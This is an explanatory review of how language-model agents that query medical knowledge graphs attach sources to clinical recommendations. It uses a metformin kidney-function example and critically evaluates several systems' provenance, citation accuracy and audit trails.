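# Traceability and auditability of clinical decision support by language-model agents that query medical knowledge graphs

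## What a source-linked recommendation is and what can be checked in it

Clinical decision support is software that gives clinicians information about a particular patient when they have a decision to make, such as a warning that two drugs interact or a reminder that a test is due. According to *Clinical Decision Support*, a guide from the US government's health information technology office (ONC), this support needs medical knowledge in a form that computers can use, data about the individual patient, and a system that combines them in real time.

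In some recent systems, a language model looks up facts in a medical knowledge graph, writes a recommendation and attaches links to the sources of those facts, usually with a log of the steps it took. The links let a doctor look at the sources instead of having to either trust the advice or ignore it. The doctor can check several different things, so it is not obvious what a check will show.

### The parts of the system

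A knowledge graph is a database that stores facts as entities (drugs, diseases, findings) joined by named relations. *Semantic Clinical Artificial Intelligence vs Native Large Language Model Performance* (Elkin, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "penicillin *treats* pneumococcal pneumonia". Each fact is an edge of the graph. Many authors call it a triple because it has three parts.

Edges in medical graphs serve quite different purposes. SNOMED CT is a common vocabulary for health records that lets different hospitals and specialties index and retrieve clinical data in the same way. BioPortal's *SNOMED CT, US Edition* describes its concepts as having unique meanings and logic-based definitions. The concepts are arranged in hierarchies, so a typical edge records that one disorder is a kind of another. The Unified Medical Language System (UMLS) combines many vocabularies, including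 SNOMED CT. Its publisher, the US National Library of Medicine, reports in *UMLS 2026AA Release Available* (2026) that it contains about 3.53 million concepts from 195 source vocabularies.

PrimeKG is a research graph, but it is closer to what a prescribing system would need. Chandak, Huang and Zitnik (2023), in *Building a knowledge graph to enable precision medicine*, built it by merging 20 databases and ontologies into 129,375 entities and 4,050,249 edges. About 30,700 of those edges are contraindications, each linking a drug to a disease for which clinicians should not prescribe it. The paper's figure of 61,350 counts each of these edges twice, once in each direction.

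To trace an edge back to a document, a reader needs its provenance, which is a record of the source, who or what extracted the statement, and when and how. Some graphs don't include this record. The published format for a PrimeKG edge has the name of the relation and two index numbers, one for each entity, but no field for a source document. Chandak and colleagues report where and when they got their data, but only for whole batches of edges. For example, they extracted drug–disease relations from the Drug Central database, which they downloaded on 1 June 2021. A system built on PrimeKG can therefore show which edge it used, but would have to find a supporting document elsewhere.

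Retrieval-augmented generation means fetching documents or edges and giving them to a language model before it answers. Elkin and colleagues built a version for questions from the US medical licensing examination. Their software first translated each question into coded medical concepts, then searched for related concepts and retrieved the edges attached to them. It kept 13 of the 40 relation types, including *treats*, *causes* and *has contraindication* but not *part of*. It then rewrote the remaining edges as English sentences and added them to the prompt with the question.

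In that design the programmers fixed the order of steps in advance. An agent is a language model that chooses its own steps: it may search, query the graph, reword the query if the result is unhelpful, and call a dosing calculator before it answers. In a multi-agent system, several agents with separate roles pass results to one another. One might summarise the patient's record, another query the graph, a third criticise the draft and a fourth write the advice. Agents may also have built the graph. *Integrating Graphs, Large Language Models, and Agents* (Jelodar, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes workflows in which language models extract edges from text and then verify, normalise and consolidate them. A condition such as "if severe" can drop out at any of these hand-overs, and the agent that writes the final answer may never have received the sentence its evidence came from.

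### Traceability and auditability

Traceability and auditability are different properties, though people often use the words as synonyms. Traceability means that someone can follow a recommendation back to the sources and steps that are said to support it. Auditability means that someone else can examine the record afterwards and test whether the system made the decision as stated.

A link beside each sentence makes a recommendation traceable, but auditing it also requires a stored record, called the audit trail. Suppose a hospital pharmacist wants to know in December why a system advised a colleague against a drug in March. The pharmacist needs the query the agent sent, the edges it got back, the laboratory values the system had at the time, the versions of the model and the graph, and a note of whether the colleague accepted the advice. The versions matter because medical vocabularies change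 often. NLM's *SNOMED CT International Edition* page lists eight monthly editions after the one for March 2026. Without version numbers, the pharmacist may rerun the query, get a different answer and be unable to tell whether the model or the graph has changed. Some earlier UMLS content can be recovered because NLM publishes history files with every relation it has dropped since 2004.

A system can be traceable or auditable without being both. If it links its advice to sources but stores no log, a prescriber can trace the advice on the day it is given, but nobody can audit it a month later. A complete log of queries and tool calls gives an auditor material to examine, but the prescriber cannot trace a sentence of the advice to its source unless the system links that sentence to a specific result. A system with both properties can still give consistently wrong advice.

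### Five questions

What a clinician or an auditor would like to know about a source-linked recommendation comes apart into five questions.

1. Does the source exist?
2. Does it support the claim, in every detail? (claim support)
3. Did it determine the answer? (faithfulness)
4. Is the source, or the edge taken from it, true and up to date? (source validity)
5. Does the statement apply to this patient, given all the relevant findings? (patient fit)

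Each of these questions requires a different test, so a system that does well on the earlier ones may not do well on the rest. A lookup shows whether the source exists. To check claim support, someone must read the source next to the claim. Testing faithfulness requires an experiment on the system. Checking source validity requires a comparison with current medical knowledge, and checking patient fit requires the patient's chart. The answers can differ even for a single drug.

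### One edge and four patients

Metformin is a tablet for type 2 diabetes. The kidneys clear it from the body, and in people whose kidneys work badly it can build up and contribute to lactic acidosis, a rare and sometimes fatal excess of acid in the blood. Doctors gauge kidney function by the estimated glomerular filtration rate (eGFR), which a laboratory calculates from the blood creatinine level, age and sex. eGFR is expressed in millilitres per minute per 1.73 square metres of body surface, and a lower value means worse kidney function.

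A graph might contain the edge *metformin, contraindicated in, chronic kidney disease*, linked to the drug's US label. The current label, for example Cardinal Health's *Metformin Hydrochloride Tablets* (2025), is more specific. Metformin is contraindicated at an eGFR below 30, and the label recommends against starting it at an eGFR between 30 and 45. For patients already taking metformin whose eGFR later falls below 45, the label calls for assessing the benefit and risk of continuing.

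| Patient | Advice that follows from the edge | Current US label |
|---|---|---|
| eGFR 50, not yet on metformin | Do not give | No kidney-based objection to starting |
| eGFR 38, not yet on metformin | Do not give | Starting not recommended |
| eGFR 38, already on metformin | Stop | Weigh benefit and risk of continuing |
| eGFR 25 | Do not give | Contraindicated |

The patient with an eGFR of 50 has chronic kidney disease. *Prevalence of reduced eGFR in European adults* restates the usual definition, from the international guideline body KDIGO, which includes anyone whose eGFR stays below 60 for three months. The edge therefore matches, and the system wrongly advises against metformin, even though its link opens a genuine label from the manufacturer.

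Whether this counts as a failure of claim support depends on whether one treats the edge or the label as the source. A program that compares the advice with the edge will find perfect agreement, but a person who opens the label will find the word "severe" and the number 30. Checking the edge against the label takes longer, but it is the check that matters to a patient.

Human authors also lose or add conditions of this sort. *Impact of Different Glomerular Filtration Rate Equations on Metformin Eligibility* (Traiwanatham, Jantarapootirat and colleagues, 2026) includes a daily maximum of 1,000 mg below an eGFR of 45 in a passage on the recommendations of the FDA, the US drug regulator. Neither the kidney impairment section of the metformin label nor the list of label changes that FDA (2016) announced has this maximum. The figure is sensible, and the British guideline, *Association of British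 Clinical Diabetologists and UK Kidney Association Joint Clinical Practice Guidelines*, has the same limit, as 500 mg twice a day. A reader who checked only that the FDA document exists, or only that the dose is reasonable, would accept the citation.

**When the source was right once.** Suppose the link led instead to a metformin label from 2015. Claim support would then look much better, and the advice would be no better at all. When the FDA first approved the drug, as NIDDK's *Metformin and Chronic Kidney Disease (CKD)* recounts, it attached a warning against use in men with a blood creatinine of 1.5 mg/dL or more and women with 1.4 or more. Take a 60-year-old man with a creatinine of 1.57. Under the 2021 version of the standard equation, CKD-EPI, his eGFR is

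142 × (1.57 / 0.9)^−1.2 × 0.9938^60 ≈ 50.

The new label no longer rules the patient out. In April 2016 the FDA reviewed the published studies, concluded that metformin is safe in mild and in some moderate kidney impairment, and required manufacturers to replace the creatinine limits with eGFR thresholds. An edge extracted in 2015 was a crude but defensible summary of its source, but nobody has updated it since and it is now false. Only an audit of a real graph can show how many of its edges have become false because their sources changed.

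Validity varies by place as well as by date. At an eGFR of 25, the US label and the British guideline both rule out metformin. *Caring for Australians and New Zealanders with kidney Impairment guidelines commentary* recommends changing the dose below 30 and stopping the drug only below 15. The same edge with the same link would therefore be sound in Boston but conflict with local guidance in Sydney.

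An over-strict edge can harm patients by keeping them from a treatment that would help. According to Blake Cameron, a physician interviewed by NIDDK, the 2016 change to metformin's warning made an estimated one million more people eligible for the drug. Cameron's team reviewed the literature and found 22 percent fewer deaths among people with diabetes and moderate kidney disease who took metformin than among those who did not. The team rated the underlying studies as fairly poor, and there were no randomised trials, so the difference may be largely because healthier patients were more likely to get metformin. Cameron still sees patients whom the old warning keeps from taking a drug that might help them.

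A correct recommendation is only weak evidence that the reasons behind it are sound. This makes the patient with an eGFR of 38 who has never taken metformin the harder case to grade. "Do not give metformin" is acceptable advice here, and a study that scored only the final recommendation would mark it correct. But the stated reason is wrong, because the graph edge records a prohibition, while the label only recommends against starting the drug and leaves room for a doctor's judgement. If the same patient had been on metformin for ten years, the edge would lead to "stop", whereas the label calls for weighing benefit and risk.

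In the example, the edge may not have influenced the system's advice against metformin. The language model's training text mentions metformin and kidney disease many times, so the model might give the same advice even if the edge were deleted. In that case, correcting the edge would not correct the advice.

Elkin and colleagues give an example that shows how hard it is to judge by eye whether retrieved edges produced an answer. In the exam question, a 24-year-old woman urinates more often than usual and is occasionally incontinent whenever she travels by air, but her examination and urine tests are normal. Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters, a small model now well out of date, wrongly chose to reassure her. With retrieved edges in its prompt, it correctly chose behavioural therapy. The four edges shown in the article connect abnormal vital signs with pneumonia, urinalysis with crystals in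 the urine, urinalysis with heavy protein loss, and oral contraceptives with missed periods. None has any evident bearing on behavioural therapy. An edge in the full file, which is in the article's appendix, may have changed the answer, or any change to the prompt might have done so. Retrieval did help this model overall, raising its score on the third part of the examination from 48.0 to 60.2 percent, but that average doesn't show which edge, if any, produced a given answer. Finding out requires removing or altering the edges and running the model again.

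Even when the threshold is correct, the right recommendation can depend on other facts in the patient's chart. Under the Cardinal Health label, someone with an eGFR of 50 who is about to have a scan with iodinated contrast dye should stop metformin at or before the scan and have kidney function rechecked 48 hours later. "Do not give" is therefore correct for that patient on that day, but the edge does not contain the reason.

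The eGFR is an estimate, and laboratories use more than one equation to calculate it. A 60-year-old man with a creatinine of 1.7 has an eGFR of about 46 under the 2021 CKD-EPI equation and about 43 under the 2009 one (without its multiplier for Black patients). Starting metformin is not recommended below 45, so he may start it only if the laboratory uses the 2021 equation. Traiwanatham and colleagues point out that the FDA names no preferred equation. In their records of 46,788 Thai patients with diabetes, switching from the 2009 to the 2021 equation moved 19 percent into a category of better kidney function. Most of those moves would not affect a metformin prescription, since the two equations agreed on which side of 45 a patient fell in 97.7 percent of cases. In the other 2.3 percent, the choice of equation could change the recommendation, so a log entry of "eGFR 46" is incomplete without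 the name of the equation.

The edge is also hard to repair. Replacing *chronic kidney disease* with *severe renal impairment, eGFR below 30*, and adding the date and country of the label, would give the right result at an eGFR of 50 and at 25. The edge would still not cover the two patients at 38. The label treats them differently depending on whether they already take the drug, and an edge with fields only for a drug, a relation and a disease cannot record that.

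## System papers: how agents attach sources to recommendations from a graph

Developers decide what to put into the graph's edges, which part of the system writes the citations, and which intermediate results the system keeps. These choices determine whether anyone can later discover that an edge like the metformin one led to wrong advice. Papers that introduce new systems describe the choices in the most detail. They also report tests, which the developers usually ran themselves.

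### From the chart to the displayed answer

Before a system can advise a doctor on whether to start metformin in the patient with an eGFR of 38, it has to translate the chart into the graph's vocabulary. *MedCoRAG* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for diagnosing liver disease in which a language model lists the abnormal findings in a case. The software looks up candidate UMLS terms for each finding, and the model picks the best match or none. *Cite What You Explore* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes BAR, a system that predicts which new diseases a patient will develop after leaving hospital. BAR uses a fixed conversion table instead, and it can start a search only from a diagnosis code that matches exactly one node of the graph. In the larger of the paper's two hospital datasets, about 45 percent of the ICD-10 codes for diseases and symptoms (4,548 of 10,183) have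 no such match.

For the metformin patient, the system is most likely to lose the exact eGFR value. Once it replaces "eGFR 38" with *chronic kidney disease*, no later step can recover the 38 from that term. The audit trail therefore needs the original value with its date and the equation used to calculate it, the term the system chose, and any findings that matched no term.

An agent can write its own queries to the graph, but some systems use queries written in advance. *The Provenance Gap in Clinical AI* (Ahmed, Dusanic and colleagues, 2026) describes one such system, HEG-TKG, in which the software fills in the name of a disease. Its treatment query retrieves two relations, *treated with* and *responds to*. If the graph stored a contraindication under any other relation, this query would not return it, and a log of the results alone would not show that it existed. An auditor therefore needs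 a log of the exact text of each query and the version of the graph, even when the query returned nothing.

A medical graph usually returns far more than a model can use, so the system prunes the results. MedCoRAG retrieves paths of up to three edges between a finding and a candidate disease and rewrites each path as a sentence. A language model then reads the sentences in batches of eight and keeps those that fit the case and the clinical guidelines. Pruning can make the advice wrong even when every citation is genuine. This happens if the system drops the edge against starting metformin but keeps *metformin, treats, type 2 diabetes*. The log should also record each discarded edge and the reason for discarding it.

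MedCoRAG divides the work among several agents. A router agent sorts cases into simple and complex. A generalist agent handles simple cases alone. For complex ones, the router calls in specialist agents, such as hepatology and nephrology agents. Each specialist supports, opposes or stays neutral on a diagnosis and judges whether the evidence is sufficient. If more than half find it insufficient, the system searches again, for up to three rounds. The generalist then decides on a diagnosis. All the specialists run on the same small language model with different instructions, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement among human specialists would be. To reconstruct such a case, an auditor needs each agent's inputs and outputs, the router's decision, and any dissent that the final report left out.

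When the system writes the answer, the language model can write the citations itself, copying identifiers from its prompt. Alternatively, the model can just select edges, and an ordinary program can print their identifiers and links. If the program copies identifiers from a list, it cannot print one that isn't on the list. Either way, the log should record which edges each sentence cites.

Before the answer appears, a program can check almost instantly that each cited identifier exists and belongs to an edge retrieved for this case. A human reader or another language model is needed to judge whether the cited edge supports the claim and applies to the patient. Rejected drafts are worth keeping, along with the final text as the doctor saw it. Hospital record systems have their own log formats for what the doctor did next.

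### An identifier for every statement

This logging assumes that each statement in the graph has a name the log can refer to and a history worth looking up. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets web standards, has a general vocabulary for describing such histories, called PROV. In PROV, an entity is anything with a history, such as a drug label or a statement extracted from it. An activity is a process that uses or produces entities. An agent is a person, organisation or program that bears responsibility. (Both "entity" and "agent" are broader here than in the rest of this subject.) A PROV record for the metformin edge would link the statement to an extraction run on a given date, and link that run to the 2025 label it used and the model version that carried it out. A reader could then trace the statement back to the label. The chain can be complete even if the statement is false,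 because it records only where the statement came from.

A claim's sources and context are awkward to store on an ordinary graph edge. *Framework for Grounding Healthcare LLMs in a Causal Knowledge Graph* (Mumtaz, Noor and Ahmed, 2026) uses assertion nodes, which represent individual claims. In its cardiovascular graph, the claim that ACE inhibitors (a class of blood pressure drugs) lower blood pressure is stored both as an edge and as a node with an identifier such as ASR_0033. The node links to the drug and the outcome, and has fields for the population, context, timing, level of evidence, and whether someone has validated the claim. Each source has its own link to the node, so ten papers can support one claim without creating ten near-identical edges.

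Assertion nodes could fix the metformin edge. One node could hold the advice against starting the drug, with "eGFR 30 to 45, not yet taking metformin" as its population, and another the advice to weigh benefit and risk in people who already take it. Someone would still have to fill in those fields, which is slow by hand. The cardiovascular graph has 257 assertions and 15 evidence sources.

Stable identifiers also let a program grade an answer by comparing the assertions the answer cites with those it should have cited. Mumtaz and colleagues count a causal claim as unsupported when the assertions retrieved for the case don't contain it. This measures agreement with the graph, so a true claim counts as unsupported if the graph lacks it, and an error in the graph counts as supported.

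### HEG-TKG: a graph built from PubMed abstracts

HEG-TKG covers six rare nerve and muscle diseases in three pairs that doctors easily confuse. One pair is Duchenne and Becker muscular dystrophy, which have similar symptoms but progress at different speeds. Ahmed and colleagues began with 101 edges from curated references and care guidelines. They then searched PubMed and reduced 4,512 records to 2,011 abstracts, which a language model screened for usable content. Two models separately extracted statements from the abstracts that passed, and each statement had to include a quotation from its abstract. Software mapped the names to UMLS codes and applied 18 correction rules for typical extraction errors, such as a gene "caused by" a disease.

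The finished graph has 6,316 edges drawn from 987 PubMed records. It also has 1,280 time anchors, which mark when events occur in the course of a disease. For example, one places the loss of walking in Duchenne muscular dystrophy at 9 to 13 years of age.

Each edge stores the PubMed identifiers (PMIDs) of its source papers, one representative quotation, the names of the models that extracted it, and an identifier computed from its subject, relation and object. When several papers support an edge, the reader sees a quotation from only one. The published list of fields does not include an extraction date. Because the identifier depends only on the subject, relation and object, two statements that differ only in the conditions under which they hold will merge, unless the models included those conditions in the subject or object.

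Each edge also has a quality tier. Curated facts are GOLD, as are facts from the literature that match a curated one. SILVER requires agreement between two extraction models or two papers, and everything else (5,456 edges, or 86 percent) is BRONZE. An edge can therefore be SILVER because two models correctly extracted the same claim from a mistaken abstract. The displayed answer converts the tiers to "High", "Moderate" and "Low" on the GRADE scale, which guideline panels use to rate the certainty of medical evidence. This is misleading because GRADE ratings depend on the quality of the studies, while the tiers mostly record how many extractions agreed. The published procedure also discards literature edges that conflict with curated ones, so the finished graph does not show the disagreement.

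### The provenance gap

Ahmed and colleagues tested the system on 36 written cases and introduced a measure for the difference between what an answer covers and what a reader can trace:

provenance gap = max(feature coverage − traceability × reliability, 0)

Feature coverage is the share of expected clinical points that appear in the answer, counted by keyword matching. Traceability is the share of the answer's claims that have a PMID beside them. Reliability is a fixed weight that the authors chose for each type of system, 0.97 for HEG-TKG. The best possible gap is 0. GPT-4.1 without the graph covered 74 percent of the expected points and cited nothing, so its average gap was 0.74. With the graph, the same model covered 72 percent, cited a PMID for 37 percent of its claims, and had an average gap of 0.37.

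The formula subtracts the share of claims with cited sources from the share of expected points covered, so an answer can improve its score by leaving out expected points. In one muscular dystrophy case, HEG-TKG covered only 38 percent of the expected points and cited sources for 45 percent of its claims, and it scored a perfect 0. In another case, it covered every point and cited sources for 22 percent of its claims, for a gap of 0.78. The two components are more informative when reported separately.

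Ahmed and colleagues also consider the 63 percent of claims without a citation traceable, because the system stores every edge it gave the model. They report an average of 181 edges per case, although their total for all 36 cases implies about 726. Either number is a lot to search for the origin of one claim, and the origin may not be among them. They prompt the model to add its own clinical expertise where the graph is sparse and to mark such passages with "Clinically". A reader therefore cannot tell from the stored edges whether an uncited claim came from the graph or from the model's training.

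### Comparison with models that have no graph

Ahmed and colleagues first tested four language models without asking for citations. GPT-4.1 gave two PMIDs, both for unrelated papers, and the other three models gave none. The researchers then told three models to cite a PMID for every claim.

| System | Distinct PMIDs | Relevant field | Real paper, unrelated field | No such record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
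| Claude Opus 4.6 | 577 | 88 | 455 | 34 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 415 | 49 | 331 | 35 |
| DeepSeek-v3 | 163 | 17 | 135 | 11 |
| HEG-TKG | 203 | 203 | 0 | 0 |

About 94 percent of the PMIDs from Claude Opus 4.6 belong to real records, but only 15 percent belong to papers in the right field. A check that only confirmed each PMID exists would have passed nearly all of them. The comparison is uneven, though, because none of these models could search PubMed, so it tested how well they remember identification numbers. A model with a search tool would have been a stronger baseline.

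"Relevant" is also a loose standard, because a script counted any paper that matched one of about 30 neuromuscular terms. One paper that passed is about myasthenia gravis of the eye muscles, but HEG-TKG cited it with a GOLD label for a claim about recovery from Guillain-Barré syndrome, a different disease. A neurologist on the evaluation panel noticed the mismatch, which the HEG-TKG paper treats as a retrieval error. But the same PMID, with the same GOLD label, is the sample citation in HEG-TKG's prompts, so the model may have copied it from there. Checking the PMID against the edges retrieved for the case could catch this kind of error, which a check that the PMID exists cannot.

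In a further comparison, GPT-4.1 received the same kinds of source as ordinary text, in ten passages of up to 500 characters each, and produced no PMIDs. Ahmed and colleagues conclude that traceability requires graph structure, but the experiment doesn't support this, because the passages came without their PMIDs. GPT-4.1 was also told only to name a source where possible, while HEG-TKG's prompt included PMIDs and an instruction to preserve them. Passages with PMIDs attached might have worked just as well as the graph.

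### Do HEG-TKG's sources support its claims?

To check whether cited abstracts supported the claims, Ahmed and colleagues drew 200 claim-abstract pairs and had GPT-4.1, the model that wrote the answers, judge them. The abstract directly supported the claim in 53 percent of pairs, was on the topic but did not state the claim in 46 percent, and contradicted the claim in 1 percent. The paper's headline figure of 99 percent "claim-support agreement" is the sum of the first two percentages.

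The full text may support some claims in the middle group, since abstracts of guidelines often only describe what the guideline covers. This may be why the abstract directly supported the claim for none of the seven GOLD citations in the sample, compared with 67 percent of the BRONZE ones. But the middle group also includes the eye-muscle paper cited for Guillain-Barré syndrome, which therefore counts towards the 99 percent. The relevant figure for a doctor who looks for the claim in the abstract is 53 percent.

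Three neurologists at one German hospital rated answers from HEG-TKG and from GPT-4.1 alone on a five-point scale. All three found HEG-TKG's answers easier to verify, by 0.67 to 1.65 points. They did not know which system had written an answer, but the visible PMIDs would have made it easy to guess. The two systems' ratings for safety for a non-specialist reader differed only slightly, and the differences could be due to chance. The two senior neurologists' safety scores for the same 11 answers were essentially uncorrelated.

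### Injected errors and language-model judges

Ahmed and colleagues also inserted 15 false statements into the evidence, for instance by swapping the antibodies of two diseases. The model still answered correctly in 12 cases, mixed the true and false versions in one, and repeated the error in two, both about treatment. One of these errors was that corticosteroids are contraindicated in Duchenne dystrophy, where they are standard care.

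The paper counts the 12 correct answers as a safety feature, and for those patients they would be. They are also evidence against faithfulness, because in those 12 of 15 cases the model answered from its training instead of from the retrieved statement. The same behavior could cause harm if the graph contained a recent correction and the model's training reflected the old advice.

All 15 errors were "detectable" in the sense that a reader could trace the answer back to the false statement. The experiment did not measure whether a busy doctor would do so. A doctor who knows that corticosteroids are standard care would be suspicious immediately, but HEG-TKG's intended readers include general practitioners who have never seen the disease.

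Developers often use language models to grade answers because clinicians' time is scarce. Ahmed and colleagues asked three inexpensive models to rate how verifiable each answer was, with the lowest score, 1, reserved for answers without citations. These judges gave HEG-TKG an average of 4.59. They gave GPT-4.1 alone 4.34, although its answers contained no PMIDs and the neurologists had rated them between 2.4 and 3.0. The judges also disagreed with one another slightly more than chance would predict. After they received a report listing which PMIDs existed and were relevant, they agreed closely. Their average for GPT-4.1 alone fell to 1.38, while HEG-TKG's rose slightly to 4.65.

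The paper concludes that language-model judges cannot detect fabricated citations without outside data. That may be true, but this comparison did not test it, because the answers contained no fabricated PMIDs. The judges' new agreement in the second round mostly reflects the revised prompt, which told them to give a low score if the report listed no PMIDs. The first-round result is still troubling, because these judges gave high marks for verifiability to text with almost nothing to verify. Stronger judges might do better, but the study did not try any.

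### BAR: citing only the edges it explored

When a patient leaves hospital, BAR estimates the risk that one of eight diseases, such as stroke or heart failure, will appear in the patient's record for the first time within 30, 90 or 365 days. It returns a risk score and up to five graph edges as evidence.

It works from PrimeKG, whose edges have no field for a source document, so Chen and colleagues had to find documents themselves. For each edge they counted the expert-curated databases that contain it and retrieved three abstracts from a fixed PubMed collection. They then calculated a score between 0 and 1:

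support = 0.4 × min(1, curated databases / 3) + 0.6 × text similarity

The software drops edges that score below 0.3, which removes about 45 percent of the candidates. It keeps an edge found in three databases even without textual support. An edge found in only one database needs a text similarity of at least 0.28, and an edge found in none needs at least 0.5.

The text similarity compares only the names of the two entities, not the relation between them, with sentences in the abstracts. An edge stating that metformin *treats* chronic kidney disease would get the same text score as one stating that metformin is *contraindicated* in it. The text half of the score therefore doesn't measure whether the literature supports the edge.

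BAR can explore further when a patient's risk is less certain. A simpler model first predicts the risk from the hospital record alone, and the software ranks that prediction's uncertainty against others for the same disease. The search budget ranges from 2 units for the most certain cases to 12 for the most uncertain. The first search uses 1.5 units and each later one uses 1.

A language model drafts a plan in which each step has a hypothesis and a description of the evidence the model expects to find. A small trained network picks the query. The software ranks the returned edges by support and relevance to the patient, then shows at most five to the language model, which selects among them. A program then checks the support scores and removes duplicates, and the language model judges whether the edges fit the hypothesis. If the step fails, none of its edges enter the evidence, and the language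 model rewrites the rest of the plan. An average case takes about four searches.

Chen and colleagues illustrate this with a patient who has atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that lets blood pool in the heart. BAR first accepted edges about pooling and clotting. It then proposed a direct step from pooled blood to an embolism in the brain, but rejected it because that edge had weak support. The revised plan went from pooling to a clot in the left atrium, then to an embolism from the heart, and finally to stroke. The longer path leads to much the same conclusion, so the rejected step was not medically wrong, but the links in the longer path are better documented and easier for a reader to check.

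A program, not the language model, writes the citation list. It sorts the accepted edges, removes duplicates and prints the top five with their support scores and sources. If BAR finds fewer than two edges, or only weak ones, it falls back on the simpler model's prediction and cites nothing. This happened in 16 percent of cases in one dataset and 20 percent in the other.

Both datasets, MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV, contain records of intensive-care patients from a Boston hospital. Chen and colleagues mainly report the area under the precision-recall curve, which is high when a model ranks the patients who will develop a disease above those who will not. A random ranking would score about 2 percent on MIMIC-III and 4 percent on MIMIC-IV.

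| Method | MIMIC-III | MIMIC-IV |
|---|---|---|
| Best model using hospital records only | 11.4 | 11.0 |
| Best competing method using a graph | 16.2 | 15.9 |
| BAR | 19.5 | 18.7 |

BAR's lead over the other methods depends on how the test is set up. When the developers excluded diseases recorded within a week of discharge, which the patient may already have had in hospital, the lead disappeared at 30 days but remained at 90 and 365 days. When every method also received laboratory values and medications, the lead on MIMIC-IV shrank from 2.8 points to 1.3. A hospital would have those data, so its lead would probably be closer to the smaller figure.

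All of BAR's citations lead to existing edges with stored sources. GPT-4o, acting as judge, found 77 percent of them relevant to the patient's risk in MIMIC-III and 74 percent in MIMIC-IV, compared with 59 and 57 percent for the best competing method with a comparable figure. About a quarter of BAR's citations therefore led to real, sourced edges that were judged irrelevant. Chen and colleagues also tested BAR after replacing half of the edges that each search returned with irrelevant ones. BAR fell back more often, but the share of relevant citations still dropped from 74 to 50 percent, so many irrelevant edges had passed the verification step. They acknowledge that nobody has tested whether the full chains of reasoning are medically correct.

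### Which designs rule out an invented citation

An invented citation is impossible only if the language model has no way to write one. BAR meets this condition, but HEG-TKG doesn't because its model types the PMIDs itself. The instruction to preserve them evidently works well, since every PMID in the test existed, but the eye-muscle paper shows that a real one can still end up in the wrong place. MedCoRAG asks its specialists to tie each justification to an item in the evidence they received, which also discourages invented citations but doesn't prevent them. Li and colleagues report diagnostic scores but no check of the citations. Agents that search live sources are at greater risk of inventing citations. Ahmed and colleagues cite a report by the developers of DeepRare, a system for diagnosing rare diseases, that it sometimes returned web addresses that do not exist.

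A rule engine, which is stricter still, applies if-then rules to the chart and records each rule it uses. When a doctor asked "why?", MYCIN, an experimental adviser on antibiotics from the 1970s, could already display the rule it was applying. For the metformin patient, the record would hold the rule (if eGFR is between 30 and 45 and the patient is not yet taking metformin, do not recommend starting it), the patient's eGFR of 38, and the conclusion. A program can turn this record into an explanation by filling in a template. The explanation is guaranteed to be faithful because the recorded rules produced the answer. If a language model rewrites it in smoother prose, that guarantee is lost unless something checks the new text against the record.

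BAR calculates the risk score from the edges it cites, the hospital record, and up to three edges that it doesn't display. A doctor can't tell from the citation list alone how much any one edge affected the score.

| Design | What writes the citation | Invented citation |
|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | The model, from memory | Common when told to cite |
| HEG-TKG | The model, copying from its prompt | Possible, none found in 36 cases |
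| MedCoRAG | The agents, referring to supplied evidence | Possible, not tested |
| BAR | A program, from accepted edges | Ruled out |
| Rule engine with templates | A program, from recorded rules | Ruled out |

Preventing an agent from inventing sources ensures only that the cited source exists. BAR's citation program can still cite a false edge as easily as a true one, and a rule engine can apply a false rule just as easily.

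### Feasible tracing and correct advice

These systems provide good evidence that tracing is practical, and that response time and token use are no longer strong reasons to leave out sources. HEG-TKG answers in 20 to 50 seconds with a commercial model. MedCoRAG takes about 33 seconds for a complex case and 10 for a simple one. BAR uses about half as many tokens as the competing method that also verifies each step.

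The same papers give little reason to think an answer with a good trace is more likely to be correct. In the pilot by Mumtaz and colleagues, GPT-5.4 chose the right treatment most often, in 95 percent of cases, when it had no graph and therefore no evidence to cite. With the fullest version of the graph in its prompt, it scored 74 percent on citing the right evidence. When Chen and colleagues removed the part of BAR's training that rewards sound citations, its citations became much less relevant but its predictions barely changed. None of the four papers reports how often well-cited answers are correct compared with badly cited ones, which would test the connection directly.

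In MedCoRAG's worked example, a 48-year-old woman has itching, jaundice and raised liver enzymes, and the system diagnoses primary biliary cholangitis, an autoimmune disease of the bile ducts. It supports the diagnosis with a guideline excerpt, a path through the graph and the reasoning of agents that agree with one another. MedCoRAG had the best overall score of the 19 systems compared on the test set, but only 21 percent of its diagnoses of this disease were correct.

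## Audits of the graphs: wrong, missing and outdated facts

Any system that draws its advice from a graph inherits the graph's mistakes. Some arise when software misreads a document or confuses two records, and others appear years later, when medical knowledge has changed but nobody has updated the edge. Several teams have tried to count these mistakes, but they checked edges against very different sources, from the original leaflet to a hospital's prescriptions, so their percentages are hard to compare.

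### How errors get in

When developers merge databases, their software has to match records that describe the same thing. *Aligning Multimodal Patient Evidence with Biomedical Knowledge Graphs for Clinical LLMs* (Du, Khan and colleagues, 2026) reports 21 diagnosis codes that mean one thing in the ninth edition of the International Classification of Diseases and another in the tenth. One of them, E8341, stands for a transport accident in one edition and an excess of magnesium in the blood in the other, so a program that ignores the edition could record a metabolic disorder for a patient who was in a transport accident.

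A model that extracts facts from text may choose the wrong relation or drop a qualifier, such as a dose or the eGFR threshold for metformin. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *MedKGent*, built a graph from ten million PubMed abstracts, and they acknowledge that abstracts often omit dosing information and subgroup results found in the full papers. Their 12 relation types include *treat* and *cause* but not *contraindicated in*, so the graph cannot properly represent the metformin warning.

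Graphs built from databases can also contain extraction errors. *Unifying biomedical knowledge in a modern multimodal graph* (Vittor, Noori and colleagues, 2026) describes OptimusKG, a graph assembled from existing databases. Some of its data on drug side effects come from a collection that a language model extracted from FDA labels.

### Comparing edges with their sources

*MEDAKA* (Sengupta, Selby and colleagues, 2025) describes a graph of 466,359 edges built from about 13,000 leaflets on the website of Ireland's medicines regulator. The team gave each leaflet to a language model five times with the same prompt and kept the edges that appeared in at least three of the five outputs. Human reviewers then checked 3,549 edges from 100 randomly chosen leaflets and judged 96.6 percent correct, 2.5 percent partly correct and 0.9 percent wrong. They also checked ten leaflets for facts the model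 had missed and found 79 out of 619, so missing facts were more common than wrong ones.

An edge counts as correct here if it matches the leaflet, even if the leaflet is wrong. Leaflets are also easy source material because they have standard headings for side effects and contraindications, and the total counts a tablet's colour the same as a contraindication. The partly correct edges may matter more than their number suggests. One lists iron as an ingredient of the painkiller OxyNorm, where the leaflet lists iron oxide. Dropping a word from a contraindication in the same way would have worse consequences.

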